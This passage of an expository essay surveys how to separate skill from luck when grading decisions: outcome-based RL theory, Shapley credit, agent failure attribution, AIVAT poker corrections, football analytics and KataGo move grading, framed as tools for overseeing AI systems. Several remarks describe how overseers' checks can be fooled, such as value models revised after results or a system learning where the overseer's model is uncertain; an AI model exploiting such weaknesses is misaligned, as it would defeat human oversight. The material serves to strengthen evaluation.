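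The method estimates value, skill and luck together by finding the functions that best satisfy the equation across many recorded runs. The runs can come from a policy other than the one used as the standard, so an overseer could grade one system's record against another system's values. But the solution is unique only if every possible transition has some chance of appearing in the data. For a decision unlike any on record, the data do not determine how much of the result was due to skill.

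In each situation, the advantages of a policy's own actions average zero when weighted by how often it takes them. A system graded against its own values therefore scores zero on average, however good or bad its decisions are. "Nature" in the equation includes everyone except the decision-maker, so Lee Sedol's late mistakes in game 2 count as luck for AlphaGo, unless the transition probabilities describe Lee closely enough to predict that move 37 would cost him time and lead to those mistakes. In that case, part of the mistakes' effect counts toward the move's advantage. The answer to the question about move 37 that nobody could settle in 2016 therefore depends on the choice of probabilities.

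### How many runs learning requires

Since 2025, theorists have worked out how much harder learning becomes when each run gives one final score and no rewards along the way. They write H for the horizon, the number of decisions in a run.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study a learner with a fixed set of recorded runs, each labelled only with the sum of its step rewards. The learner finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then trains as if it had observed them. They prove that this is no harder than learning from true step rewards, up to factors that grow as a power of H.

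The proof assumes that the result is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates considered, and that the recorded runs include each relevant action, in each relevant situation, often enough. Theorists had usually expected learners to need coverage of whole sequences of actions, but Jia and colleagues show that coverage of the separate steps is enough. This is much easier to get. Suppose a task has 100 steps, with two options at each, and the choices in the recorded runs were random. Any one option at any one step then appears in about half of the runs, which is plenty, while any complete sequence of 100 choices appears about once in 2^100 runs.

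Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that finding a policy within ε of the best takes about H⁴/ε² runs, under similar assumptions plus a further condition on the learner's value functions. This is both an upper and a lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how well the data cover the best policy. Earlier work had put the minimum with step rewards at about H³/ε², so learning from totals alone takes about H times as many runs. In Ren and Xie's hardest case, each step has two options and there is no randomness in what follows, so the extra factor comes entirely from seeing only the total of the H rewards.

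The number of runs grows as H⁴ only if ε stays fixed as H grows. Each step in this setting can earn up to 1, so the total can reach H, and ε is measured on that scale. If the aim is to get within, say, 10% of the maximum total, ε grows in proportion to H and the number of runs grows as H², so doubling the number of decisions takes four times as many runs. Ren and Xie also show that the learner can succeed using only comparisons of which of two runs was better, with the same dependence on H.

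Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses what to try and has no recorded runs to start from. It needs about C·H³/ε² runs, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. This bound isn't directly comparable with H⁴/ε² because they scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. C, the coverability, is small if some single mix of situations and actions would cover every policy the learner might consider. The bound also requires the learner's candidate functions to include the true rewards and values, and to remain adequate when the learner updates them by looking one step ahead. Even then, the learner has to estimate rewards and values together. If it settles on a reward model first, it can get stuck exploring places that never expose the model's errors.

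Without bounded coverability, the number of runs needed can be exponential even in a task with only two decisions. Chen and colleagues construct such a task, in which the rewards depend on d features of the situation and action. About d²/ε² runs are enough when there is a reward after each decision, but the number has to grow exponentially in d when only the total is available. The difficulty comes from adding the rewards together rather than from the length of the series, because the sum hides a pattern that is easy to find in the separate rewards.

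Some tasks, such as a mathematical proof or a long computation with no way to recover from an error, succeed only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that learning such tasks from final results can require on the order of 2^H runs, where H is the number of steps, even if nothing is random and every option appears in about half of the data.

A lock with 20 switches illustrates why. If each attempt earned one point per correct switch, someone trying random settings could compare the average score with switch 7 up to the average with it down. The two would differ by a full point however the other switches were set, so a modest number of attempts would be enough to find each switch's correct position. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a random setting opens it about once in a million attempts, and all the other attempts look identical, whether one switch was wrong or all 20 were. Ren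 and Xie describe the label as informative on only an exponentially small set of runs. From their formula, getting the expected shortfall in success probability below one eighth takes at least about 262,000 runs with 20 steps and 275 billion with 40.

This exponential growth in the number of runs needed is a worst case that applies to learners that start far from a working solution. Records from a strong system are usually much more informative. A system that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole task about 37% of the time. A wrong choice at one step lowers that success rate to zero, and a few dozen comparable runs are enough to show the difference. Ren and Xie also find a middle ground, where the result isn't a simple sum but different step rewards still produce noticeably different results, and the number of runs needed remains a power of H.

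All of these theorems concern learning a good policy, which is easier in one respect than grading a past decision, because a policy can be within ε of the best and still choose badly in rare situations. The fitted step rewards also aren't reliable grades for individual steps. Adding 0.1 to every reward at step 3 and subtracting 0.1 from every reward at step 8 leaves all the totals unchanged, so the two versions can't be distinguished from any number of final results. A learner can ignore the difference because it only has to choose between options at the same step, but an overseer who wants to know whether step 3 or step 8 contributed more cannot. Jia and colleagues' guarantee accordingly limits the error in a policy's expected total, not the error at each step.

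### Replaying a run with different decisions

Counterfactual methods start from a run that has already happened and estimate what other decisions would have led to. Hindsight credit assignment, introduced in 2019, compares how likely an action is to have been taken, given the result, with how likely the policy was to take it before the result was known. At the clinic where doctors toss a coin between the 90% drug and the 80% drug, half of all patients get the better drug, but about 53% of those who recover have had it. Dividing 53% by 50% gives 1.06, and multiplying that by the clinic's overall cure rate of 85% gives 90%, the better drug's true cure rate. The method still needs many patients to estimate the 53%, and it works only if the recorded result includes whatever distinguishes a deserved success from a lucky one.

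Li and colleagues take a recorded run, replace some of its actions with actions drawn from a baseline policy, and simulate the run again. They reuse the recorded chance events as long as the new run matches the old one, and draw new events once it diverges. Reusing events cancels out much of the luck when they compare the two results.

Changing one action at a time isn't enough when actions depend on each other. Suppose a task requires two correct steps and the baseline policy would have got both wrong. Replacing either step with the baseline's choice turns success into failure, so each step appears to deserve full credit, and the credits add up to twice the result. Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages the effect of replacing an action over every order in which the actions could be replaced. In this example, each step gets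 half the credit. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the actual result and the result under the baseline policy.

Li and colleagues test their method on a task designed to separate skill from luck. The first of 100 actions leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward, and no later action matters. They argue that a good method should give no credit to the last action on the luck branch, and should give the first action more credit for a success on the skill branch than for one on the luck branch. Of the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own gave no credit to the last action on the luck branch, and only their own ranked the two first actions in the order they wanted.

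It is debatable whether the advantage fails this test. The paper's illustration uses a policy that chooses at random. Such a policy wins half the time whether or not it takes the skill branch, so the first action has an advantage of zero in both cases. That is the right grade if decisions are judged by their expected results. The Shapley credit measures how much an action contributed to this particular result, which helps explain what happened but doesn't measure how good the choice was.

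When the method was used as a training signal, several older methods matched or beat it with no noise added to the rewards, but it beat all of them when the noise was substantial. Hindsight credit assignment failed with and without noise because the two branches end in the same observation. In another task, a chain in which every action had to be correct, the method was the only one that kept succeeding beyond 10 steps, although it also needed a special way of replaying past runs. Its success rate still fell as the chains got longer, and it used more simulation in total than the other methods on this task.

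The credits also depend on the baseline, just as the grade of the doctor's prescription did. In a small maze where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps, a baseline that moves at random spreads the credit almost evenly. A baseline that heads for the goal but ignores walls and can't use the key leaves almost no credit for the steps after the door.

### The same credit for every token

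Group relative policy optimisation, a common way of training language models on checkable tasks, assigns credit much more crudely. In this method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program marks each one. The trainer subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark, divides by the standard deviation, and gives the resulting number to every token in the answer. If two of eight answers are correct, each token in the correct ones gets about +1.73 and each token in the others about −0.58. The tokens in a wrong step therefore get +1.73 if the model later corrects it and reaches the right answer, while those in nine sound steps get −0.58 if a mistake in the tenth makes the answer wrong.

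When a model only writes text, the next situation is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so the luck terms are all zero and the result minus the starting value is exactly the sum of the tokens' advantages. The group average estimates that starting value. Before the rescaling, then, the method gets the total roughly right but credits all of it to each token. This is good enough for training, because tokens that make no difference appear in right and wrong answers alike and their credit cancels out over many questions. But it is useless for grading one step in one answer. The luck terms also return once the model uses tools or websites whose responses vary.

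Developers can do better because they can restart a model from any point in its answer. If 60% of the continuations from just before a step succeed but only 20% of those from just after it do, the step has an advantage of about −0.40. Experiments with step-by-step supervision often get their labels this way. Jia and colleagues prove that, when a learner can run such continuations, the advantages of any policy can serve as optimal step rewards. Action values can't always do so, because they include how good the situation already was, and a model rewarded with them gets credit again at every step for earlier progress.

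### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

AI agents produce long logs of reasoning, web searches and messages, and when an agent fails, its developers want to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the error by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, a judge model had to name the responsible agent and the decisive error.

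They define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones are adjusted to be correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a harmless early mistake qualifies if all the later ones are also corrected. In practice, three experts read the logs and picked the mistake they thought most serious. This took about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers before the group discussed them.

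The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best at finding the exact step, at 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have scored about 21% and 12%. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero in logs of 93 to 130 steps. Even so, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across all the logs of one system.

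Results have improved a lot since then, partly because researchers now reorganise the log before a model judges it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used which earlier information, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another left out a film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The method correctly identified step 16 as the error. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) also builds a map of the run, and its judge consults the original log only where necessary. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that first narrows down the candidate steps.

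| Method | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When, average of its two parts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically designed systems (10 steps at most) | 71.2% | 55.2% |
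| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system (up to 130 steps) | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row comes from Who&When Pro, a newer and larger collection. *ReCast* (2026) reports that its 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. The labels don't depend on expert opinion because the location of each error is already known. But the errors are also much easier to find. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the same model reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 17.9% of failures in the older collection and 69.7% in Who&When Pro.

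Inserted errors can also leave clues in the text that reveal where they are. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step on its own and so cannot check it against the rest of the run. On the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record their reasoning, it found the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on those labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when reasoning text was added after the error. Untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9 points, so the high scores of methods like Deng and colleagues' don't necessarily come from such clues.

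The clues matter less for errors that agents make on their own. On another collection, Xu and Gao's classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. An overseer is looking for natural errors, so the original Who&When is probably the better guide to what these methods can do. But its labels come from people who could recognise the mistake once they found it, and people may not be able to do that with a superhuman agent's mistakes.

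Even a good reader also can't establish from a log alone that a step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should restore the agent to that point, change only that thing, and let the agent continue. Several research groups already do versions of this, but none that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports measuring whether the restored run behaves like the original when nothing is changed.

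A test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggests that this check is necessary. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored each one, and continued with a fixed policy. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The mismatches occurred because the saved states left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every run matched. The final grade was the same in all of these tests, so an overseer who compared only the grades would have missed every mismatch. Developers who use a model through a company's servers often can't control its randomness this way, and have to compare many continuations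 of the changed and unchanged runs instead.

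## Removing luck and grading single moves in games and sport

In poker, an overseer has nearly everything needed to split a result into skill and luck, because the odds of each card are known and strong programs can estimate the value of a hand. In team sports, analysts have to estimate the probabilities from past matches. Both methods use a value model, which is a formula or neural network that estimates V(s). The model can correct a player's total score for luck, which makes the player's policy easier to judge, or grade single decisions. A rough model is good enough for correcting a score, but the grade of a single decision is only as accurate as the model.

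### Correcting a score for luck

Statisticians remove luck from a score with control variates. A control variate is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the score and whose true average is already known. The quality of a poker player's cards is an example, since good cards tend to win money and a fair deck treats everyone alike in the long run. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula. If v is the score, w the control variate and ω its known average, then

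corrected score = v − c(w − ω),

where c sets the size of the correction. A player who had better cards than average loses some of the winnings, and a player who had worse cards gets something back. With the best choice of c, the correction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance, where ρ is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

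A method called MIVAT applies this to one chance event at a time. For each card, the evaluator subtracts the estimated value of the hand after the card and adds back the expected value before it. Suppose one card is still to come and a quarter of the possible cards would help the player. The value model estimates the hand at +11 chips after a helpful card and −1 after any other, so its expected value before the card is ¼ × 11 + ¾ × (−1) = +2 chips.

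| Card | Chips the player finally wins | Value after the card | Expected value before it | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +12 | +11 | +2 | 12 − 11 + 2 = +3 |
| Unhelpful | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 + 1 + 2 = +2 |

The raw scores differ by 13 chips, and the corrected scores differ by one. The evaluator has removed the luck term of the skill-and-luck decomposition.

The correction doesn't favour anyone, even if the value model is badly wrong. Suppose the model valued the cards backwards, putting the hand at −100 after a helpful card and +100 after any other. The expected value before the card would be +50. The correction would be +150 a quarter of the time and −50 the rest of the time, which still averages zero. Any other numbers would also average zero, because the evaluator subtracts one value and adds back the average of all the values it could have been. A bad value model therefore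 makes the corrected scores noisier but doesn't change their long-run average, and statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

MIVAT corrects only for the luck of the cards. Good poker players also make random choices, because an opponent can exploit a player who never bluffs or always does. If a program's policy is to bluff 30% of the time in some situation, then whether it bluffs on a given hand is also luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) extends the correction to these choices. When a player's policy is known, the method treats each of that player's random choices as another chance event. It also replaces the hand the player actually held with an average over all the hands the player could have held. This is valid because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way.

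In a test over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation of the score from 26.0 to 21.3 chips per hand, while AIVAT reduced it to 8.1. With AIVAT, a match therefore needs about a tenth as many hands to reach the same precision as the uncorrected score. The reduction depends on how well the value model fits the game. In a much smaller poker game, where Burch and colleagues could calculate nearly perfect values, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. It removed 75% when the opponent played at random and the values fit less well.

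A saving of this size matters because matches against people are slow and expensive. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit). Professionals regard that as a huge margin, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

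### A losing record from a winning player

In one well-known experiment, correcting for luck reversed the apparent result. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, over 10,000 hands in which one copy of it played against five professionals. The 13 professionals who took part had each won at least $1 million at poker. According to Kim and Sandholm, Pluribus's raw score was a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $7 with a big blind of $100. But the standard error was 88 thousandths, so the raw score was compatible with Pluribus being much better or much worse than the professionals.

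After the AIVAT correction, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. A program with no advantage would do at least that well about 2.8% of the time. Raw scores would have required about 124,000 hands to reach the same precision.

Kim and Sandholm say that AIVAT showed Pluribus to be superhuman. The experiment with five professionals is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the 95% interval for Pluribus's win rate runs from about −1 to +97 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In a second experiment, which also supports the claim, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

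Brown and Sandholm could not correct the individual professionals' scores in the same way, because nobody knows how often a given professional would have bluffed in some situation or how they would have played other cards. Kim and Sandholm had a similar problem when they reanalyzed the published hands. Without Pluribus's policy, they could correct only for the cards, and an older way of learning the values from data reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85. Part of the gap between 85 and 25 may be due to a weaker value model, but knowing the policy clearly helps a lot. An overseer should therefore record the option an AI system took and also the probabilities it gave to its options, because human decision-makers can't supply such probabilities.

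Evaluators now use AIVAT on language models. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, each over 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. The known policy in these matches is GTO Wizard AI's.

| Model | Raw score, in big blinds per 100 hands | Luck-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
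| GPT-5.3 (high reasoning) | −22.2 | −18.2 |
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 |

By chips won, two of these models beat GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program, and the other two lost heavily. After the correction, all four lost at about the same rate. For GPT-5.4, averaging over all the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces the score from 29.1 to 5.5. Removing the effect of lucky cards subtracts another 9.6, and removing the effect of GTO Wizard AI's random choices that happened to favor GPT-5.4 subtracts 13.8, which leaves −17.8.

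The corrected score still measures a policy against only one opponent. Provost and colleagues point out that their benchmark detects choices that lose chips on average against GTO Wizard AI but misses choices that a player makes too often or too seldom. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who plays at random, but an opponent who notices the habit will win every time. No grade for a single throw could reveal this mistake, because rock is a good choice on any one occasion and the mistake is always choosing it. The same is true of a bluff, and of any other decision that is good only if the other side can't predict it.

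With less luck in the scores, matches can also be much shorter. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines the correction with a test that, like the one chess programmers use, lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. In 15 runs of two-player no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54, and the typical match could stop after about 57 hands. But the stopping rule relied on an approximation and gave false positives in 12.4% of the resampled matches with corrected scores, compared with about 1.8% with raw scores. One difficulty is that corrected scores have no known limit, whereas a raw score can't exceed the 200 big blinds each player starts with. An overseer who stops this early should probably ask for a wider margin than the approximate test requires.

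### Why the value model has to come first

The corrections average zero only if the evaluator finalizes the value model before seeing the hands. In the earlier example, an evaluator who already knows that the helpful card came could change the model's value for that card from +11 to −100. This would lower the expected value before the card to about −26, so the correction would become +74 and the player's corrected score would rise from 3 chips to 86. If the evaluator used this model on new hands, the other cards would cancel the error on average, but they can't cancel it on a hand that has already been played.

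Kim and Sandholm let an optimiser choose the value of every situation in the Pluribus hands to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. Correcting the scores is meant to reduce their variance, and an earlier paper had recommended training value models this way. All 14 players then appeared to win by more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Poker players consider even 100 immense, and the players can't all win, because one player's gain is another's loss. The standard errors were mostly below 70, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the statistics.

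They then set the optimiser to target statistical significance. For every player, it found one value model under which the player appeared to have won and another under which the same player appeared to have lost on the same hands, with every p-value below 10⁻⁶³. Kim and Sandholm know of no published study that made this mistake, and they say that the original Pluribus results are correct. But the experiment shows that value estimates can mislead an overseer in either direction if a system or its developer produced or revised them after the results were in.

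Evaluators can learn a value model from the same match they are evaluating if they score each hand with a model that wasn't trained on it. Kim and Sandholm divided the data into ten parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other nine.

They also suggest getting more out of an imperfect value model by giving less weight to hands where its estimates are less certain. Some models output an uncertainty estimate for each situation, which an evaluator can use to calculate the variance of each corrected score. Each hand is then weighted by the inverse of that variance. On the Pluribus data, this reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, which corresponds to 43% fewer hands for the same precision. However, Kim and Sandholm had trained this value model on few hands, and without the weighting its scores were noisier than the raw scores, which had a standard error of 88. Compared with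 the raw scores, the saving is about 27%.

The weighting can also introduce bias. If the model's estimates are least certain for large pots, and a player makes most of their money in large pots, the weighted average will understate how well that player does. Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias in their data at about 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand, much less than the 24 thousandths they cut from the standard error. They argue that the bias should be zero under the assumptions of their type of value model. Accepting a small bias for a lower standard error seems reasonable in poker, where a player would find it hard to predict which hands the evaluator's model will estimate poorly. It would be less safe with a system that could learn where its overseer's model is uncertain.

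### Fourth downs

All of this improves the estimate of a policy. To grade a single decision, the evaluator has to compare the values of the options directly, so errors in the value model no longer cancel. If the model rates one option three points too high, the grade is wrong by three points.

Fourth-down choices in American football show how this works. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and if it succeeds it gets four more. On the fourth down, the coach chooses between trying to gain the remaining yards, known as going for it, kicking a field goal for three points, and punting, which means kicking the ball to the opponents so that they start further away. If the team goes for it and fails, the opponents take over where the play ended.

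Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, describe the standard way to compare these options. Analysts train a model on past games to predict who will win from the current situation. Their own model uses the score, the time left, the position of the ball, the remaining timeouts and the betting market's forecast before the game, among other things. Separate models estimate how likely an attempt or a kick is to succeed. The win probability (WP) of going for it is then

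WP(go) = P(success) × WP(after success) + P(failure) × WP(after failure).

The calculation for a field goal has the same form. For a punt, the team's win probability is one minus the opponents' win probability from where they can expect to get the ball.

In week 10 of the 2023 season, the New England Patriots were four points behind the Indianapolis Colts in the third quarter. They were 17 yards from the end zone and needed three yards. Brill and colleagues' model gives these estimates:

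| Option | Chance of success | WP after success | WP after failure | WP overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |
| Punt | | | | 32.0% |

Going for it comes out 1.1 percentage points ahead, although it fails more often than not. Confirming a gap of that size from results alone would take about 31,000 games with each option. The value model needs far fewer because it learns from every kind of situation. But a well-known public model by the analyst Ben Baldwin put the gap at 3.6 points for the same play and rated going for it a "strong" choice. At least one of the two models must therefore be off by more than the 1.1 points that Brill and colleagues found.

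A grade also depends on the measure of success. Earlier football analysts compared options by expected points, and *Kicking for Goal or Touch?* (2025) uses an expected-points framework for a similar choice in rugby. Brill and colleagues consider this the wrong measure for football, because teams want to win, not to maximize their average score. Late in a game, the option with the most expected points can be very different from the one with the best chance of winning. A team two points behind with a few seconds left should take an almost certain three points, even if another option would score more on average.

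### Criticising only stable verdicts

Brill and colleagues had data on 600,825 plays from 2006 to 2021. These came from only 4,101 games with a winner, and every play in a game shares one result, as do the positions in each of AlphaGo's training games. Brill and colleagues therefore estimated that the effective sample size was about half the number of plays.

To find out how much this matters, they used bootstrapping, which simulates alternative histories of football. They drew games at random from the real data, allowing repeats, and redrew the possessions within each game. They refitted all the models to each of 101 such datasets and counted how often each option came out better. In the Patriots example, going for it came out better in 56% of the datasets and the field goal in 44%. The 90% interval for the advantage of going for it ran from −4 to +5 points.

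Brill and colleagues call a verdict confident if at least 83% of the versions agree with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% do. Of all fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022, 48% had a confident verdict and 27% an uncertain one. Most verdicts with an estimated advantage above 4 points were confident, as were about a fifth of those below 1 point. Decisions with small advantages are worth getting right because the gains add up over a season.

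They conclude that analysts shouldn't penalise a coach for going against an uncertain verdict, however large the estimated advantage, because the advantage may be noise. The same rule is sensible for any overseer with a value model. Before criticising a choice, the overseer should check whether the verdict stays the same when the model is refitted to resampled data. If it changes, the overseer should say that nobody knows which option was better. A narrow loss afterwards adds almost nothing to the case against the choice, though such losses often lead coaches to change their tactics.

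The rule still allows criticism of coaches. Where the verdict was confident, coaches chose correctly on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked but only 49% of those where they should have gone for it. A coach who always kicked would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second, so the 91% is less impressive than it seems. Together, the two figures show a strong preference for kicking. This finding about the coaches' policy is much more secure than any single grade behind it, provided the errors in those grades are not all biased in the same direction.

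Bootstrapping shows how much a verdict depends on which games happened to be in the data, but every refitted version of the model shares the same simplifications, so they might all lean the same way to some extent. The public data give the distance to go in whole yards, so a team that needs a few inches can look the same as one that needs a full yard. The data also leave out which play the coach had in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles' short-yardage play, the "tush push", succeeded much more often than the league average. All 101 versions could favor a kick for the Eagles and be wrong, because the coach knew something that none of them included. A stable verdict is therefore necessary but not sufficient for fair criticism, and an overseer should first ask what the decision-maker knew.

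*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), a review of basketball research, proposes checks for analysts who want to turn statistics into recommendations. One is whether every input was available at the time of the decision. A value model that uses later information, such as a player's full-season average, penalises a coach for not knowing the future. Another is whether the analyst compared the recommended action with credible alternatives. According to the review, analysts are wrong to treat either a model's predictive accuracy or a good outcome as proof that a recommendation improved the decision. A model that accurately predicts who wins can still be wrong about the small differences between options, because most of its accuracy comes from easy cases, such as a team that is 20 points ahead.

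### A superhuman judge of human moves

Go has no shortage of value models, and the best are much stronger than any human. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and then estimated the win rate after that move and after the human's. The Decision Quality Index of the human move is

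DQI = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human move).

If KataGo's move wins 52% of the time and the human's move wins 49%, the human's move scores 97%. Shin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move, for a total of 58 billion.

Professional play hardly improved by this measure from 1950 to 2016, then improved sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average. Moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before used to score about 0.6 points lower than other moves, but this gap shrank to about 0.1.

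Final results could never have shown this. When professionals play each other, one wins and one loses, so their average success rate is 50% every year, whether they are all getting better or worse. Even in an experiment designed for the purpose, detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take more than 100,000 games on each side. Grading the moves with a strong outside judge revealed it in games that were already on record.

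KataGo's grades are credible because it plays much better than the players it grades. It makes mistakes too, but they are usually smaller than a professional's, so when its evaluation and a professional's choice differ by several points, the professional is probably wrong. The evidence for this is ultimately that programs of this kind consistently beat professionals. We can be less confident in a grade when the gap in win rate is smaller, and a human might not be able to follow up KataGo's preferred move as well as KataGo could.

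A subtler problem affects the later years, because professionals now train with programs like KataGo and may have learned its mistakes as well as its insights. KataGo would rate both highly. Shin and colleagues tested whether players were simply copying by removing the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and they found a similar improvement in the rest. Exact copying therefore can't be the whole explanation. Players may still have absorbed some of the program's misjudgements along with its general style, although KataGo is so strong that most of what they absorbed was probably sound.

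### Who grades the strongest player

The method fails if KataGo is used to grade its own moves. The move being graded and the move it is compared with are then the same, so the difference is zero and the DQI is 100% by definition, however good or bad the move is.

Suppose a position has two reasonable moves, with true win rates of 60% and 55%. The program estimates them at 58% and 61%, so it plays the second. It grades this move as perfect and puts its chance of winning at 61%, but the true chance is 55%, five percentage points lower than with the other move. This is worse than random error, because a program that always plays the move it rates highest will tend to pick moves it has overrated. Its estimates for the moves it chooses are therefore too high on average, for the same reason that chess programmers overestimate the changes that pass their tests.

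Grading a program's moves with a similar program doesn't help much. Two programs with similar networks and training are likely to overrate the same moves, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. People have found serious weaknesses in superhuman Go programs that the programs' own evaluations missed. An overseer who checks a system with another copy of it, or with its previous version, should expect to find occasional mistakes but not errors that both versions share.

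Deeper search solves part of the problem. A Go program usually plays better when it has more time to search, so an overseer can have it re-analyse its earlier moves with a hundred times as much search and look for any it would no longer play. The program's assessment of its own moves is then no longer perfect by definition, and the overseer can confirm that the slower version is stronger by playing the two versions against each other. But the deeper search still relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network's evaluations are wrong for a whole class of positions, searching further ahead may only lead to more positions of that class.

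An overseer can also check a program's value estimates against its estimates for later positions. If an estimate is right, later ones shouldn't drift from it in a predictable direction, because it is already the average of the values that can follow. Suppose a program's estimated chance of winning falls by an average of three percentage points in the ten moves after a certain type of sacrifice. Then its estimates at the time of the sacrifice were about three points too high, and the overseer can discover this without understanding the sacrifice. The check needs many similar positions, but fewer games than counting wins would, because later estimates contain less luck than final results.

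In a single game, a sudden fall in the estimate can show roughly where to look for a mistake, even if the fall comes late, as it did in game 4 against Lee Sedol. A reviewer can go back to the position before AlphaGo's mistake, make the program search the continuation Lee actually played, and see whether its preferred move changes. Chess players analyse lost games in much the same way, working backwards from the point where the loss became obvious. Evaluations become more reliable as the game nears its end, and in the final moves they can be exact.

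An overseer can also compare two moves by playing the game out from each one. These rollouts don't depend on the value model, but if the same program plays both sides, neither side will exploit a mistake that the program can't detect. Later estimates can miss such mistakes too. AlphaGo's fell only after Lee had found a strong reply and followed it up. If the opponent never finds the refutation, the estimate may stay high until the game is won.

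Catching some mistakes doesn't require a strong judge. Provost and colleagues asked the language models to explain each poker decision, and found that GPT-5.3, the best of them, misread its own cards about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Anyone who can see the cards can spot this error, however the hand turned out. These misreadings explain only part of the gap to GTO Wizard AI. The rest comes from choices that would look reasonable to a casual reader, and Provost and colleagues could identify those only by comparing them with a stronger player's.

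## Judging treatment decisions from patient outcomes

A doctor can't replay a case the way a Go program replays a position, and some patients are much sicker than others before treatment. A surgeon who loses 8 patients in 100 may be careless, or colleagues may send them their hardest cases. Medical statisticians have worked on both problems for decades, and their methods are the best guide to judging decisions when cases differ and nobody sees the result of the option not taken.

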